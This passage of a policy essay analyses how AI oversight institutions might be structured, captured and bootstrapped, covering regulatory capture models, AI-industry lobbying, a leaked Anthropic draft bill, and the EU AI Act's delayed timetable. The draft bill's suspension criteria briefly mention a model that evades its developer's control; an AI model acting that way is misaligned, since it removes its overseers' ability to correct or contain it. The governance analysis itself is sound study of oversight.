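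Voluntary AI standards could gain legal force through trade agreements. WTO members must generally base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards. If WAICO ever issued technical standards, a member might argue that they count as international standards because the organisation is open to every state. A European regulator could then face a trade complaint for choosing a different standard. Governments that regard a voluntary text as harmless should check which binding agreements could later refer to it.

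### One body or many

In 2023 the founders of OpenAI proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that the world would instead get a set of overlapping institutions. That prediction has been right so far, but whether a single body would be better is still an open question.

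Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined whether AI governance should be centralised in 2020 by comparing the history of trade, environmental and security institutions. They found two main reasons to centralise. A single body can gather political power that scattered bodies lack, and governments save money when they attend one set of meetings. The savings matter most to poor countries, which may be unable to send experts to a dozen forums. A well-designed central body could also discourage forum shopping and keep rules consistent.

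Their reasons against were slowness, brittleness and a dilemma about membership. Strict rules keep states out, while rules mild enough for everyone to accept may achieve little. World trade talks illustrate the slowness. In 1947, 23 countries completed the opening round in about seven months. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 and eventually involved 123 countries, took more than seven years.

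The WTO also shows how brittle such a body can be. Its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, needs three members to decide a case. The United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few members were left. A government that loses a case can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing, because the Appellate Body cannot hear the appeal. The EU, China and several others agreed on a substitute in 2020, but it covers only those that join.

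Cihon and his colleagues did not firmly favor either a central body or separate ones. They thought a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation if states could not easily change it, and they advised watching whether the separate bodies began to coordinate on their own.

People who favour many bodies often draw on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She studied police forces in American cities in the 1970s and found that small departments often served their neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, but that crime laboratories worked better when several departments shared them. Ostrom called a system polycentric when many independent centres make decisions while taking account of one another. She later applied the idea to climate change, arguing that cities, regions and countries should act without waiting for a single global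 treaty.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for AI in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, mainly based on speed. They argue that networks of institutions are the only form of international cooperation that can keep up with the technology. Several bodies can try different methods at once, and the rest can copy whatever works.

The choice is easier to see if fragmentation and polycentric governance are kept apart:

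| Design | Conflict | Speed | Damage if one body fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central body | Rare among members, who argue inside it instead | Slow to agree, but each decision then applies to all members | Severe, since nothing else does its job |
| Many bodies that coordinate | Some, with a way to settle it | Fast for willing groups, slower for universal rules | Limited if another body can take over |
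| Many bodies that ignore one another | Frequent once their rules bind | Fast to publish texts, slow to change conduct | Each failure is small, but gaps may go unnoticed |

AI governance today is closer to the last row than its defenders admit. Ostrom's independent police departments worked under the same state laws and courts, which could settle disputes between them. Floridi similarly objects that overlapping institutions bring benefits only if they have some way to negotiate where their mandates meet, and that AI institutions have barely begun to do this. Even *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), which advocates a polycentric system for AI, relies on the federalism and checks and balances of liberal democracies. WAICO's members and the signatories of the Paris Call share no such framework.

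The argument about limited damage also applies poorly to AI. A poor police department mostly harms its own town, but if a lenient overseer lets a company release a dangerous model for anyone to download, people in every country can use it, however careful their own overseers are. Against that kind of failure, having many bodies protects people only as well as the weakest one a developer can choose.

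A central body would not automatically close that gap, because a state that stays outside it can still host the developer. No one can currently bring both the United States and China into such a body, and a body without them would not cover most of the leading companies. Chesterman observes that the great international institutions were founded after catastrophes, as the UN was after the Second World War.

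Ostrom's findings on police suggest a more modest division of labour. Several institutes can test models in parallel and catch one another's mistakes, much as in patrol work, though a company may also have to win over several overseers. Warning other countries about a dangerous incident is more like running a crime laboratory, because an alert is of little use if each group of states keeps its own list. The Paris Call's signatories have promised to share alerts, but the two countries with the most advanced AI industries have not.

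## How capture works when there are many overseers

A developer that can choose among overseers will probably look for a lenient one. It may also be able to capture an overseer, gradually shifting that body's decisions in the developer's favour.

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of capture in 1971. He argued that, as a rule, an industry "acquires" its regulation and gets most of the benefit, for example through rules that keep new competitors out. Suppose a rule would cost each of 10 million people $5 and give one company $40 million. The public would lose $50 million, more than the company would gain, but hardly anyone would spend a week fighting over $5, while the company could spend $10 million on lobbying and still gain $30 million.

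Stigler's theory makes capture look more certain than it is. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, for example, although most large airlines objected. The theory is more useful as a guide to who will turn up when a regulator makes a decision that few other people are watching.

### Four routes

**Money** is the most visible route to capture. Companies can donate to the politicians who set a regulator's budget, or pay the regulator directly. Industry fees supply nearly half of the FDA's budget, though the law sets the fees and a company pays whether or not the FDA approves its product. An auditor is more exposed to capture than the FDA if its clients can switch to another auditor.

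The prospect of a later job in the industry can influence officials. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later moved to private firms had tended to pursue their cases harder, perhaps to show off their skill. There were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington.

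A company can capture an overseer through **information** when the overseer can't test a product itself and has to rely on the company's account, even if its officials are honest. X's risk reports, for example, left out Grok.

**Shared outlook** is the hardest form of capture to detect. The legal scholar James Kwak called it "cultural capture" in 2013, after studying how American regulators treated banks before the financial crisis. Officials may adopt an industry's view because they admire its people or meet them far more often than they meet the public. AI overseers are vulnerable because many people who understand the leading models have worked at the companies that make them.

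### What an overseer's silence is worth

In 1986 Jean Tirole, a French economist who later won the Nobel prize, modelled collusion between a supervisor and the party it supervises. His model has three parties, which here can be a legislature, an inspector and Tarnbrook, the invented AI company. The legislature wants to know whether Tarnbrook's AI model is safe. Tarnbrook knows, and the inspector sometimes finds proof of a flaw. She can hide the proof, but she can't fabricate any.

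Let *R* be what Tarnbrook gains if she hides it. Tarnbrook would share some of this gain with her, but secret deals are wasteful. No court will enforce them, and the promise of a future job may cost the company more than it is worth to her. If Tarnbrook must spend *c* dollars to give her a benefit worth one dollar, the most she can get for her silence is:

*R* / *c*

The legislature can prevent the deal by making an honest report worth at least that much to her. If *R* is $20 million and *c* is 4, the report must be worth $5 million. No civil servant gets such a bonus, so the legislature would have to change *R* or *c* instead. A two-year ban on joining the industry makes the inspector harder to pay. If it raised *c* to 10, the reward she needs would fall to $2 million. The legislature could also lower *R* by choosing milder penalties, because Tarnbrook would then gain less from hiding the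 flaw. Heavy fines are therefore less attractive than they look, at least where inspectors are easy to corrupt.

The model covers deals, so it explains capture through money and jobs better than capture through a shared outlook. An inspector who sincerely believes Tarnbrook's account of a flaw isn't hiding anything in exchange for a favor, so no reward will change what she reports.

### Splitting the inspector's job

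Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that dividing powers between regulators can make collusion harder. A regulator who knows everything about a company can work out how large a bribe to demand for staying silent. If two regulators each know only part of the information, neither can be sure what its own silence is worth to the company, because that depends on what the other has found.

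A simplified example shows part of the benefit. Suppose Tarnbrook loses a total of $20 million if anyone reports a security flaw, a privacy flaw, or both. An inspection has an even chance of finding each flaw, and no money is lost in making secret deals.

- **One inspector** checks both and finds at least one flaw 75 percent of the time. The legislature must then pay her $20 million to outbid Tarnbrook, so honesty costs it $15 million on average.
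- **Two inspectors** check one flaw each. If both find something, neither has any silence to sell, since the other's report would cost Tarnbrook the $20 million anyway. The legislature has to outbid Tarnbrook only when exactly one inspector finds a flaw. That happens half the time, so the average cost is $10 million.

This works only if each inspector expects the other to report. If Tarnbrook can make one deal with both, they are effectively a single inspector. They also need different evidence, which neither can forge, and an honest legislature that compares their reports. Even then, separation has drawbacks not covered in the example, such as duplicated work and conflicting demands on companies.

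AI overseers often fail the condition about evidence, as when two of them rely on the same company's risk report.

### Five approvals

Whether capture lets a harmful AI system through depends heavily on the rule for combining overseers' decisions. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose five bodies review such a system, and each has a 10 percent chance of being captured by the developer. A captured body always approves the system, and an honest one always rejects it.

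If the five risks are independent and every body must approve, the system passes with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If any single approval is enough, it passes unless all five are honest, so the probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Now add a 5 percent chance that one shared cause captures all five at once:

| Rule | Independent capture only | With the shared cause added |
|---|---|---|
| All five must approve | 0.00001 | 0.05 |
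| Three of the five must approve | 0.009 | 0.06 |
| Any one approval is enough | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The shared cause makes the strictest rule about 5,000 times more likely to fail. Adding five more bodies would barely help, since the same cause would capture them too. Under the loosest rule, ten bodies are worse than five, because the chance that at least one is captured rises to 0.65. The decision rule and the bodies' independence therefore matter more than their number.

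Requiring approval from all the bodies blocks more safe systems. If each of five honest bodies mistakenly rejects one safe system in ten, and the mistakes are independent, only 59 percent of safe systems will get through all five. A company that captured just one body could also use it to block a rival.

Real arrangements rarely have a formal vote, but many resemble one of these rules. A chatbot in Europe needs something like everyone's approval, because several authorities can each restrict it under a different law. A company that picks its own auditor needs only that auditor's approval. If each of 20 auditors has a 10 percent chance of being lenient, the company has an 88 percent chance of finding a lenient one. Developers can likewise look for a lenient country when governments compete to host them.

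Shared causes of capture are easy to find in AI governance. Several bodies may rely on one company's documents or recruit from the same few laboratories. A government can also pressure all its agencies at once, so a company that influences the government doesn't need to capture each agency separately.

### Industry influence on AI policy

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of capture in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. Most were concerned that capture would lead to weak rules or none. The interviews record what the experts believed two years ago and don't measure how much companies changed any decision.

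Spending has since grown. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta still spent far more, at more than $26 million in 2025, though much of that went to lobbying on subjects other than AI.

Election spending is larger. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The industry Stigler described wanted one thing from the state, but AI companies are paying to push legislators in different directions. That makes capture by a united industry less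 likely, though it may not help the public much if every side depends on an AI company's money.

People also move between governments and AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's AI institute when he was prime minister, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. He said he would give the money to charity, and the conditions of his appointment barred him from lobbying the government for a time. In the United States, the investor David Sacks advised the White House on AI while remaining at his venture capital firm, under ethics waivers. Neither case proves that a decision changed. A ban on all such moves would leave governments with fewer people who understand the technology.

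There is more direct evidence that evaluators depend on developers. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, disclosed in August 2025 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of its GPT-5 report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR isn't paid for these evaluations, so OpenAI's leverage came from access. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied organisations complained to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory, independent audits and government-set standards.

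### Anthropic's draft bill

An unusually detailed example of agenda-setting came on 16 October, when Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented proposals the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

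The 37-page draft bill would make the Commerce Department the regulator of the most powerful models. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The biggest developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to check their models every 180 days. The evaluators' fees could not depend on their findings. States could no longer write their own rules on these subjects, but would keep their laws on children, privacy and consumer protection. The penalty amounts were still in brackets or blank.

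Blocking a dangerous model would take several steps:

1. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk reports it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
2. The department petitions a single federal court in Washington. No other agency or official may suspend a model.
3. The department shows that the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.
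4. The court decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It must consider the harm that an order would cause to the developer, its users and the public.
5. If the court agrees, it can suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, first objects that evaluators could certify themselves and would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

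Bullock's objection bears most directly on capture. The draft forbids fees that depend on the result, but a developer could still decline to rehire an evaluator after a bad report. In Tirole's terms, the developer can use the next contract to pay for silence. And because the developer picks the evaluator, it needs to find only one lenient firm in the market.

Anthropic's own co-founder Jack Clark had helped design a safer version. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that companies buy oversight from private regulators. Governments would license those regulators, set the outcomes they must achieve and audit their results. The leaked draft kept the market for private oversight but omitted government licensing.

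The second objection was to the court procedure. Hashim quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who noted that under the draft, the court would weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risks. Calvin concluded that the draft probably made it harder to restrict a model than it is under existing law. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

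Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, failures to contain a model and AI that automates AI research. But Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, calls the draft a bad joke and rejects the idea that an AI company should write its own laws.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him at length. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. His answers to the main criticisms were:

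- **State law.** Anthropic would revise the wording to make clear that states keep an important role, including in setting standards for evaluators.
- **Blocking models.** The power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. But the bar should not be so high that the government never uses the power.
- **Risk thresholds.** The figures came from California law, though it was probably time to reconsider them.

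In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had not read the text, that his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document, and that the wording on state law was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also said the company's position had not changed. In June, its position was that state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposals, Quartz (2026) reported.

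The reply is strongest on the danger of abuse. When Anthropic released its June proposals, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A company in that position has reason to want a judge to review a hostile official's decisions. Judges can also protect the public from an agency that has fallen under a rival's influence. But Mowshowitz argues that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court later. He also points out that the evaluator the developer picked might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. A court that owes the department no deference would then judge a case based largely on evidence from the developer's own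 contractor. A short emergency suspension with a quick hearing would address both worries better than the draft did.

The reply is less convincing about evaluators. Letting states set standards would help, but a developer might still look for the state with the lowest standards unless the bill prevented it.

None of this shows that Anthropic had captured anybody. Congress had not adopted the draft, and companies are entitled to propose laws. The company's record also doesn't fit a simple story of self-interest. In 2024 it asked California to rely on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", in a letter quoted in the online discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. By June 2026 it wanted binding regulation. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said the law would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did, so complying would be little burden to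 them. But it also welcomed exemptions for smaller companies, which a company trying to keep competitors out would normally oppose.

### Measuring capture

The enforcement gap that Ruan proposes as a sign of capture can be written as a fraction:

gap = 1 − (cases in which the overseer acted / cases in which its mandate required action)

Suppose a regulator should have acted in 100 cases, half of them against large developers and half against small ones, and acted in 60. The gap is 0.4. That figure is the same for two very different regulators:

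| | Acted against large developers | Acted against small developers | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator A | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0.4 |
| Regulator B | 15 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0.4 |

Regulator A may have too few staff. Regulator B looks more suspicious because its leniency favours large developers. But large developers have better lawyers and more complicated products, so an honest regulator might also lose or avoid more cases against them. Regulator A could also be captured, since a regulator captured by the whole industry would be lenient with every developer.

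To tell these explanations apart, researchers need more than the totals. They can check whether leniency towards a company began after it hired a senior official, or compare similar cases handled by officials with and without ties to the industry, much as Tabakovic and Wollmann did with patent examiners. They can also give old files to outside reviewers who don't know which company is involved. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a demanding standard in 2014. A claim of capture should say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry and that the industry intended this.

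The fraction is also reliable only if someone outside the regulator decides which cases required action. If the regulator decides this itself, it can shrink the gap by leaving out cases it would rather not pursue. A regulator that relies on companies to report incidents may also leave out cases it never hears about.

An industry that helps write a mandate may not need to weaken its enforcement later. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who ran a few easy tests every 180 days might have done everything the law required, leaving no gap between the mandate and its enforcement.

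## The order in which oversight institutions must be created

If governments licensed AI evaluators, a developer would find it harder to hire a lenient one. But someone has to create the licensing authority first, and it may need staff vetted by another body and a court to hear appeals. This is the bootstrapping problem. Sometimes there is no workable order for creating these institutions, but more often there is one that takes longer than the law allows.

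### Arrows and loops

One way to look for a workable order is to draw each institution as a point, with an arrow to every institution it needs first. A safe order, in which no institution starts work before the ones it needs, exists only if the arrows form no loop.

If there is no loop, following the arrows eventually leads to an institution that needs no other. Creating that one, erasing it from the drawing and repeating until no points are left gives a workable order. In a loop, each institution needs another member to exist first, so none of them can be created.

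Suppose a small country wants to license AI models and plans five institutions:

1. **A register of voters**, which lists who may vote.
2. **A court**, whose judges the voters elect.
3. **An accreditor**, which decides who may audit AI models. The court hears appeals against its refusals.
4. **Auditors**, who need the accreditor's approval.
5. **A licensing body**, which reads the auditors' reports and decides whether a company may sell a model.

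Each of the five institutions depends on the one before it, so only this order is safe. If each takes six months to set up, the licensing body, which comes last, opens after 30 months, and a delay in setting up any of the five delays its opening by the same amount.

The timetable depends on the longest chain of institutions that must be created one after another, not on the total number of institutions. If the accreditor could start without the court, the country could build the register and the court while it set up the accreditor and the auditors. The licensing body would then open after 18 months.

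Suppose the legislature, worried about electoral fraud, requires the register's staff to get approval from the licensing body. This adds an arrow from the register to the licensing body and closes a loop, so none of the 120 orders works any more. The mistake is easy to make, because the people drafting rules for election staff may never have read the rules for AI auditors.

An interim register can break the loop because its staff can start work without the licensing body's approval. Voters use this register to elect the judges. The other institutions follow in order, and finally the licensing body approves the staff of a permanent register. At six months a step, the sequence takes three years.

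The interim register should expire, or its unapproved staff could stay for good. But if it expires after exactly three years and the auditors are a month late, the country will have no register for that month. Even after the register expires, judges elected from a faulty list stay in office unless the law requires a new election. The legislature could avoid these problems by asking another body to approve the staff, which would remove the dependency.

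Such loops are harder to spot by eye when there are dozens of institutions, but a computer can find them quickly if someone has written down all the arrows. Ruan's plan for AI-run institutions starts with eight.

### The founding paradox

Constitution-makers face an older form of the problem. The authority they are founding cannot approve them, because it doesn't exist yet. Only the old authorities can give them permission, and they may be about to replace those authorities.

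*Constitutional Bootstrapping in Philadelphia and Paris* (1993), by the social theorist Jon Elster, examines two cases of constitutional bootstrapping. Elster used the term for the process in which an assembly cuts its ties with the authorities that convened it, according to a definition quoted on I-CONnect, a constitutional law blog.

In 1787 the Continental Congress, the weak national government of the newly independent American states, called a convention in Philadelphia to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation. Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* lists three ways in which the delegates ignored their instructions. They wrote a new constitution, asked special state conventions to ratify it instead of the state legislatures, and decided that nine states would be enough, although the Articles required all thirteen.

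The French king summoned the assembly of 1789, and many delegates arrived with orders from their constituents to give him an absolute veto and to let the nobles, clergy and commoners vote as separate blocs. The assembly disregarded both orders.

Elster thinks the results in Philadelphia and Paris were to be expected, and he sums up the danger as "Let the kingmaker beware of the king". Nobody would call such an assembly if the old regime worked well, so the assembly's members have little reason to obey that regime's instructions.

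A new regulator that drafts its own permanent mandate would also be tempted to strengthen itself and weaken other institutions. Elster found that parliaments that wrote constitutions, as in Poland in 1921 and France in 1946, tended to strengthen parliament and weaken the executive.

One answer to the paradox is to seek approval afterwards. The Continental Congress sent the Philadelphia draft to the states without endorsing it, and all thirteen had ratified it by 1790. But late approval can be less free than it looks. The last states to decide, for example, had to either join the new union or stand alone.

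The philosopher Christopher Zurn argues in *The Logic of Legitimacy* (2010) that the paradox depends on treating legitimacy as a threshold that a government must cross at its founding. If legitimacy is instead an ideal that institutions can approach over time, a founding body can begin with an imperfect claim to authority and improve it. This is a sensible way to judge an interim overseer, provided someone can check whether it is improving.

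### Ways to get started

Founders usually rely on one of four devices, or a combination of them. Each can go wrong in its own way.

An **interim body** does the job until the permanent one is ready, but its members may come to prefer the delay. The Czech constitution of 1992 created a Senate, partly to provide seats for members of the dissolving Czechoslovak parliament. Until senators were elected, the lower house exercised the Senate's powers. Elster reports that the deputies broke the deal because they wanted to keep rivals out of the public eye, and in 1995 they still hadn't scheduled an election. Czech voters elected the first Senate in 1996.

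An expiry date is meant to prevent this, but legislators can extend it. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers an end date of December 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. If legislators don't extend the date and the successor is late, nobody does the job.

A **borrowed institution** is an existing institution that takes on a new task. It has staff, powers and a budget from the first day, but its founders designed it for something else.

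A **preparatory commission** builds a permanent organisation before the treaty behind it has legal force. The best-known one that lasted was created for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The treaty's organisation needs a working detection network from the day the treaty enters into force, but it can't legally exist before that day. The signatory states therefore established the commission on 19 November 1996 through the *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization*. The commission's own account, *The Preparatory Commission*, describes it as an interim body created for this reason.

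It started badly. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, the more than 100 states taking part were supposed to agree on a four-month work programme and a budget of up to $4 million, but instead they argued over who would get the senior posts. That argument became linked to the budget and the organisation's structure, and blocked nearly every decision that wasn't procedural.

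The commission recovered, but the treaty still has not entered into force, and the interim body is now 30 years old. Entry into force requires ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can block it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States and China signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization has built about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, and its network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But it can't use the organisation's strongest legal power, sending inspectors to a suspected test site, until the treaty enters into force.

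The chemical weapons treaty required 65 ratifications from any states, so no single state could block it. Its preparatory commission began work in 1993, and a permanent organisation replaced it in 1997. But with a threshold as low as WAICO's three ratifications, a few early members can settle the rules before others join. A global AI inspectorate would need the United States and China, but naming them as required members would give each a veto over its creation.

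### The EU AI Act's timetable

The EU AI Act is the main modern test of sequencing, because its rules for high-risk AI depend on several institutions that didn't exist when it became law in August 2024.

The law sets only general requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight. European standards organisations turn these into technical standards, and the law presumes that a company following an official standard complies with the matching requirement. National authorities enforce the rules and approve the testing firms, known as notified bodies, that assess some systems before sale. The Commission must also explain which systems count as high-risk.

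| Step | Planned date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards for high-risk AI | 30 April 2025 | Missed; the EU still described them as delayed in July 2026 |
| National authorities named | 2 August 2025 | Late in a number of countries |
| Approval of notified bodies | Possible from 2 August 2025 | Late; existing product testers may fill in |
| Commission guidelines on what is high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Still a draft in July 2026 |
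| Duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | Now 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Now 2 August 2028 |

The planned order was sound. The standards were due 15 months before the first duties and the authorities a year before, so no step depended on a later one. The plan failed because the early steps took longer than expected while the date for the duties was fixed. A dependency diagram can show which institution must come first, but not how long it will take to build.

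The European Union said in the Digital Omnibus that it was postponing duties because standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) notes that the regulation appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, only six days before the first of those duties would have applied.

The Commission's original draft, from November 2025, tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, according to FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. The duties would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that these were ready, or on a fixed final date if it never did. The adopted law replaces this trigger with a fixed timeline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

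A trigger would have produced the right order more often, but it would also have given power to whoever controlled it. Employees of AI companies sit on the committees that write the standards, and a company that wanted to postpone its duties would have had a reason to have them work slowly. Fixed dates remove that incentive and let companies plan, but they leave the EU exposed to the same problem if the standards are not ready by December 2027. The Omnibus only says that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in time.

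Testing firms that already assess medical devices, lifts and other products may also assess the AI inside them, if an earlier review has confirmed that they are independent and competent enough. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

In the introduction to the Omnibus, the European Union says these firms have the power for 18 months from 27 July 2026. The binding article sets a deadline for applying but doesn't clearly end the power then. If the power ended in January 2028, there would be a gap of about six months before the duties for these products begin. Even if it continued, national authorities might have to process many applications in those six months.

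A shortage of testing firms can't explain the delay for most stand-alone systems, because only the biometric ones, such as facial recognition, ever need an outside assessor. Tarnbrook could assess its own court tool, but without a finished standard it would have to decide for itself what the law's accuracy requirement means in practice.

### Sequence or politics

Missing institutions explain why the EU considered a delay, but they don't fully explain the delay it chose. The duties could have started without the standards, because the standards are voluntary, companies could have complied in another way, and the Commission could have issued its own specifications. Without the standards, though, each company would have had to guess what the law required, and authorities in 27 countries might have judged those guesses differently.

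The missing authorities were a more serious obstacle, because a duty has little effect if nobody enforces it. But governments caused this obstacle by not naming their authorities within the year they were given. That was a short time to pass a law and find a budget, but it was possible. The delay helped create the case for postponing the rules.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, also publicly called for a two-year pause. The Omnibus delayed the rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in products.

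Some of the Omnibus's other changes have little to do with sequence. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Companies now only have to support their staff's learning, a change made mainly to reduce the burden on small firms. The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into machinery law, with matching safety requirements due by August 2028. Legislators cited overlap between the two laws as a reason, and no missing institution made the move necessary. The Omnibus also tightened the Act by banning AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

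Most likely, some delay was reasonable because the institutions had to be created in a certain order, and politics determined the length of the delay and what else went into the same law. If the order had been the only concern, the EU could have kept the Commission's trigger and left the rest of the Act unchanged.

The delay's effects will also outlast it. The duties don't apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The European Union has clarified that selling a single unit before then exempts later units of the same type and model. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that never has to meet the rules, because the maker sold its first copy in November 2027. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, which should cover Tarnbrook's court tool.

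### The case for borrowed institutions

Most governments have avoided a long sequence by giving AI to bodies they already had. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a developer at the frontier of AI. They found 144 bodies with some part in governing general-purpose AI:

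- 31 were new bodies created for AI;
- 84 were older bodies that had since received a formal AI mandate;
- 29 were older bodies whose work reached AI without one.

Nearly four in five therefore existed before they took on a role in AI. Only nine of the 144 were dedicated AI regulators, and even that count includes bodies with no enforcement powers, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

The older bodies are much more likely than the new ones to have enforcement powers. About 48 percent of all 144 bodies have them, but only four of the 31 new ones do, and one of those four exists only in a Kenyan bill. By subtraction, well over half of the older bodies have them. These figures cover only legal powers, and Schwab and colleagues did not measure whether the bodies had the staff to use them. They also chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

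Borrowing an existing regulator's authority is fast. Financial supervisors, for example, already know which firms they supervise, meet them regularly and can punish them. Of the 55 recommendations in Schwab and colleagues' sample that a regulator had some power to enforce, 15 were in financial regulators' guidance, even though none of that guidance was a statute. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. A new AI regulator would need years to acquire such authority.

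However, a borrowed body is often a poor fit because it usually keeps its original reporting triggers. Data protection authorities hear about leaks of personal data, and financial supervisors about outages and suspicious payments. If an AI model fails dangerously without causing any of these, a company may not have to tell anyone. South Korea's general AI law places binding duties on developers, but the only channel Schwab and colleagues found there for reporting serious incidents was voluntary guidance for financial companies. A proposed rule may close part of that gap.

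Governments can sometimes adapt existing institutions to AI instead of creating a new body. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority told banks and other firms to report suspicions involving deepfakes or generative AI through the existing channel. India's computer emergency response team added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report within six hours. Both changes were quick because they altered only the criteria for reporting.

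Extending a borrowed body's authority is harder. The central bank in Abu Dhabi expects banks to have outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. If Tarnbrook sold its loan-scoring tool to a bank there and the review found a flaw, the central bank could press the bank to stop using the tool, but it could not order Tarnbrook to fix the underlying model, which other customers would still be using.

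Several governments are trying to solve this by building expertise first and adding duties later. Schwab and colleagues found this order in the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Singapore, Nigeria's draft law and parts of EU policy. The order is sensible because a regulator that can't test a model will struggle to set rules for it. But nothing forces a government to add the duties. Of the eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, only the EU has given that body the power to act on what it finds. The others could end up like the test-ban commission, which has good instruments but no right to inspect.

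## Why every overseer seems to need another

Even if a government sets up its AI institutions in a workable order and gives them the right to inspect, the Wisconsin defendant can still ask who checks the clearinghouse that accredits Tarnbrook's testers. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. About five centuries earlier, a character in Plato's *Republic* called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

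### The premises and the ways out

The accountability regress follows from three premises:

1. Anyone who holds power over others needs an overseer.
2. Overseeing is itself a power, because an overseer can punish, expose or spare.
3. Nobody oversees themselves adequately.

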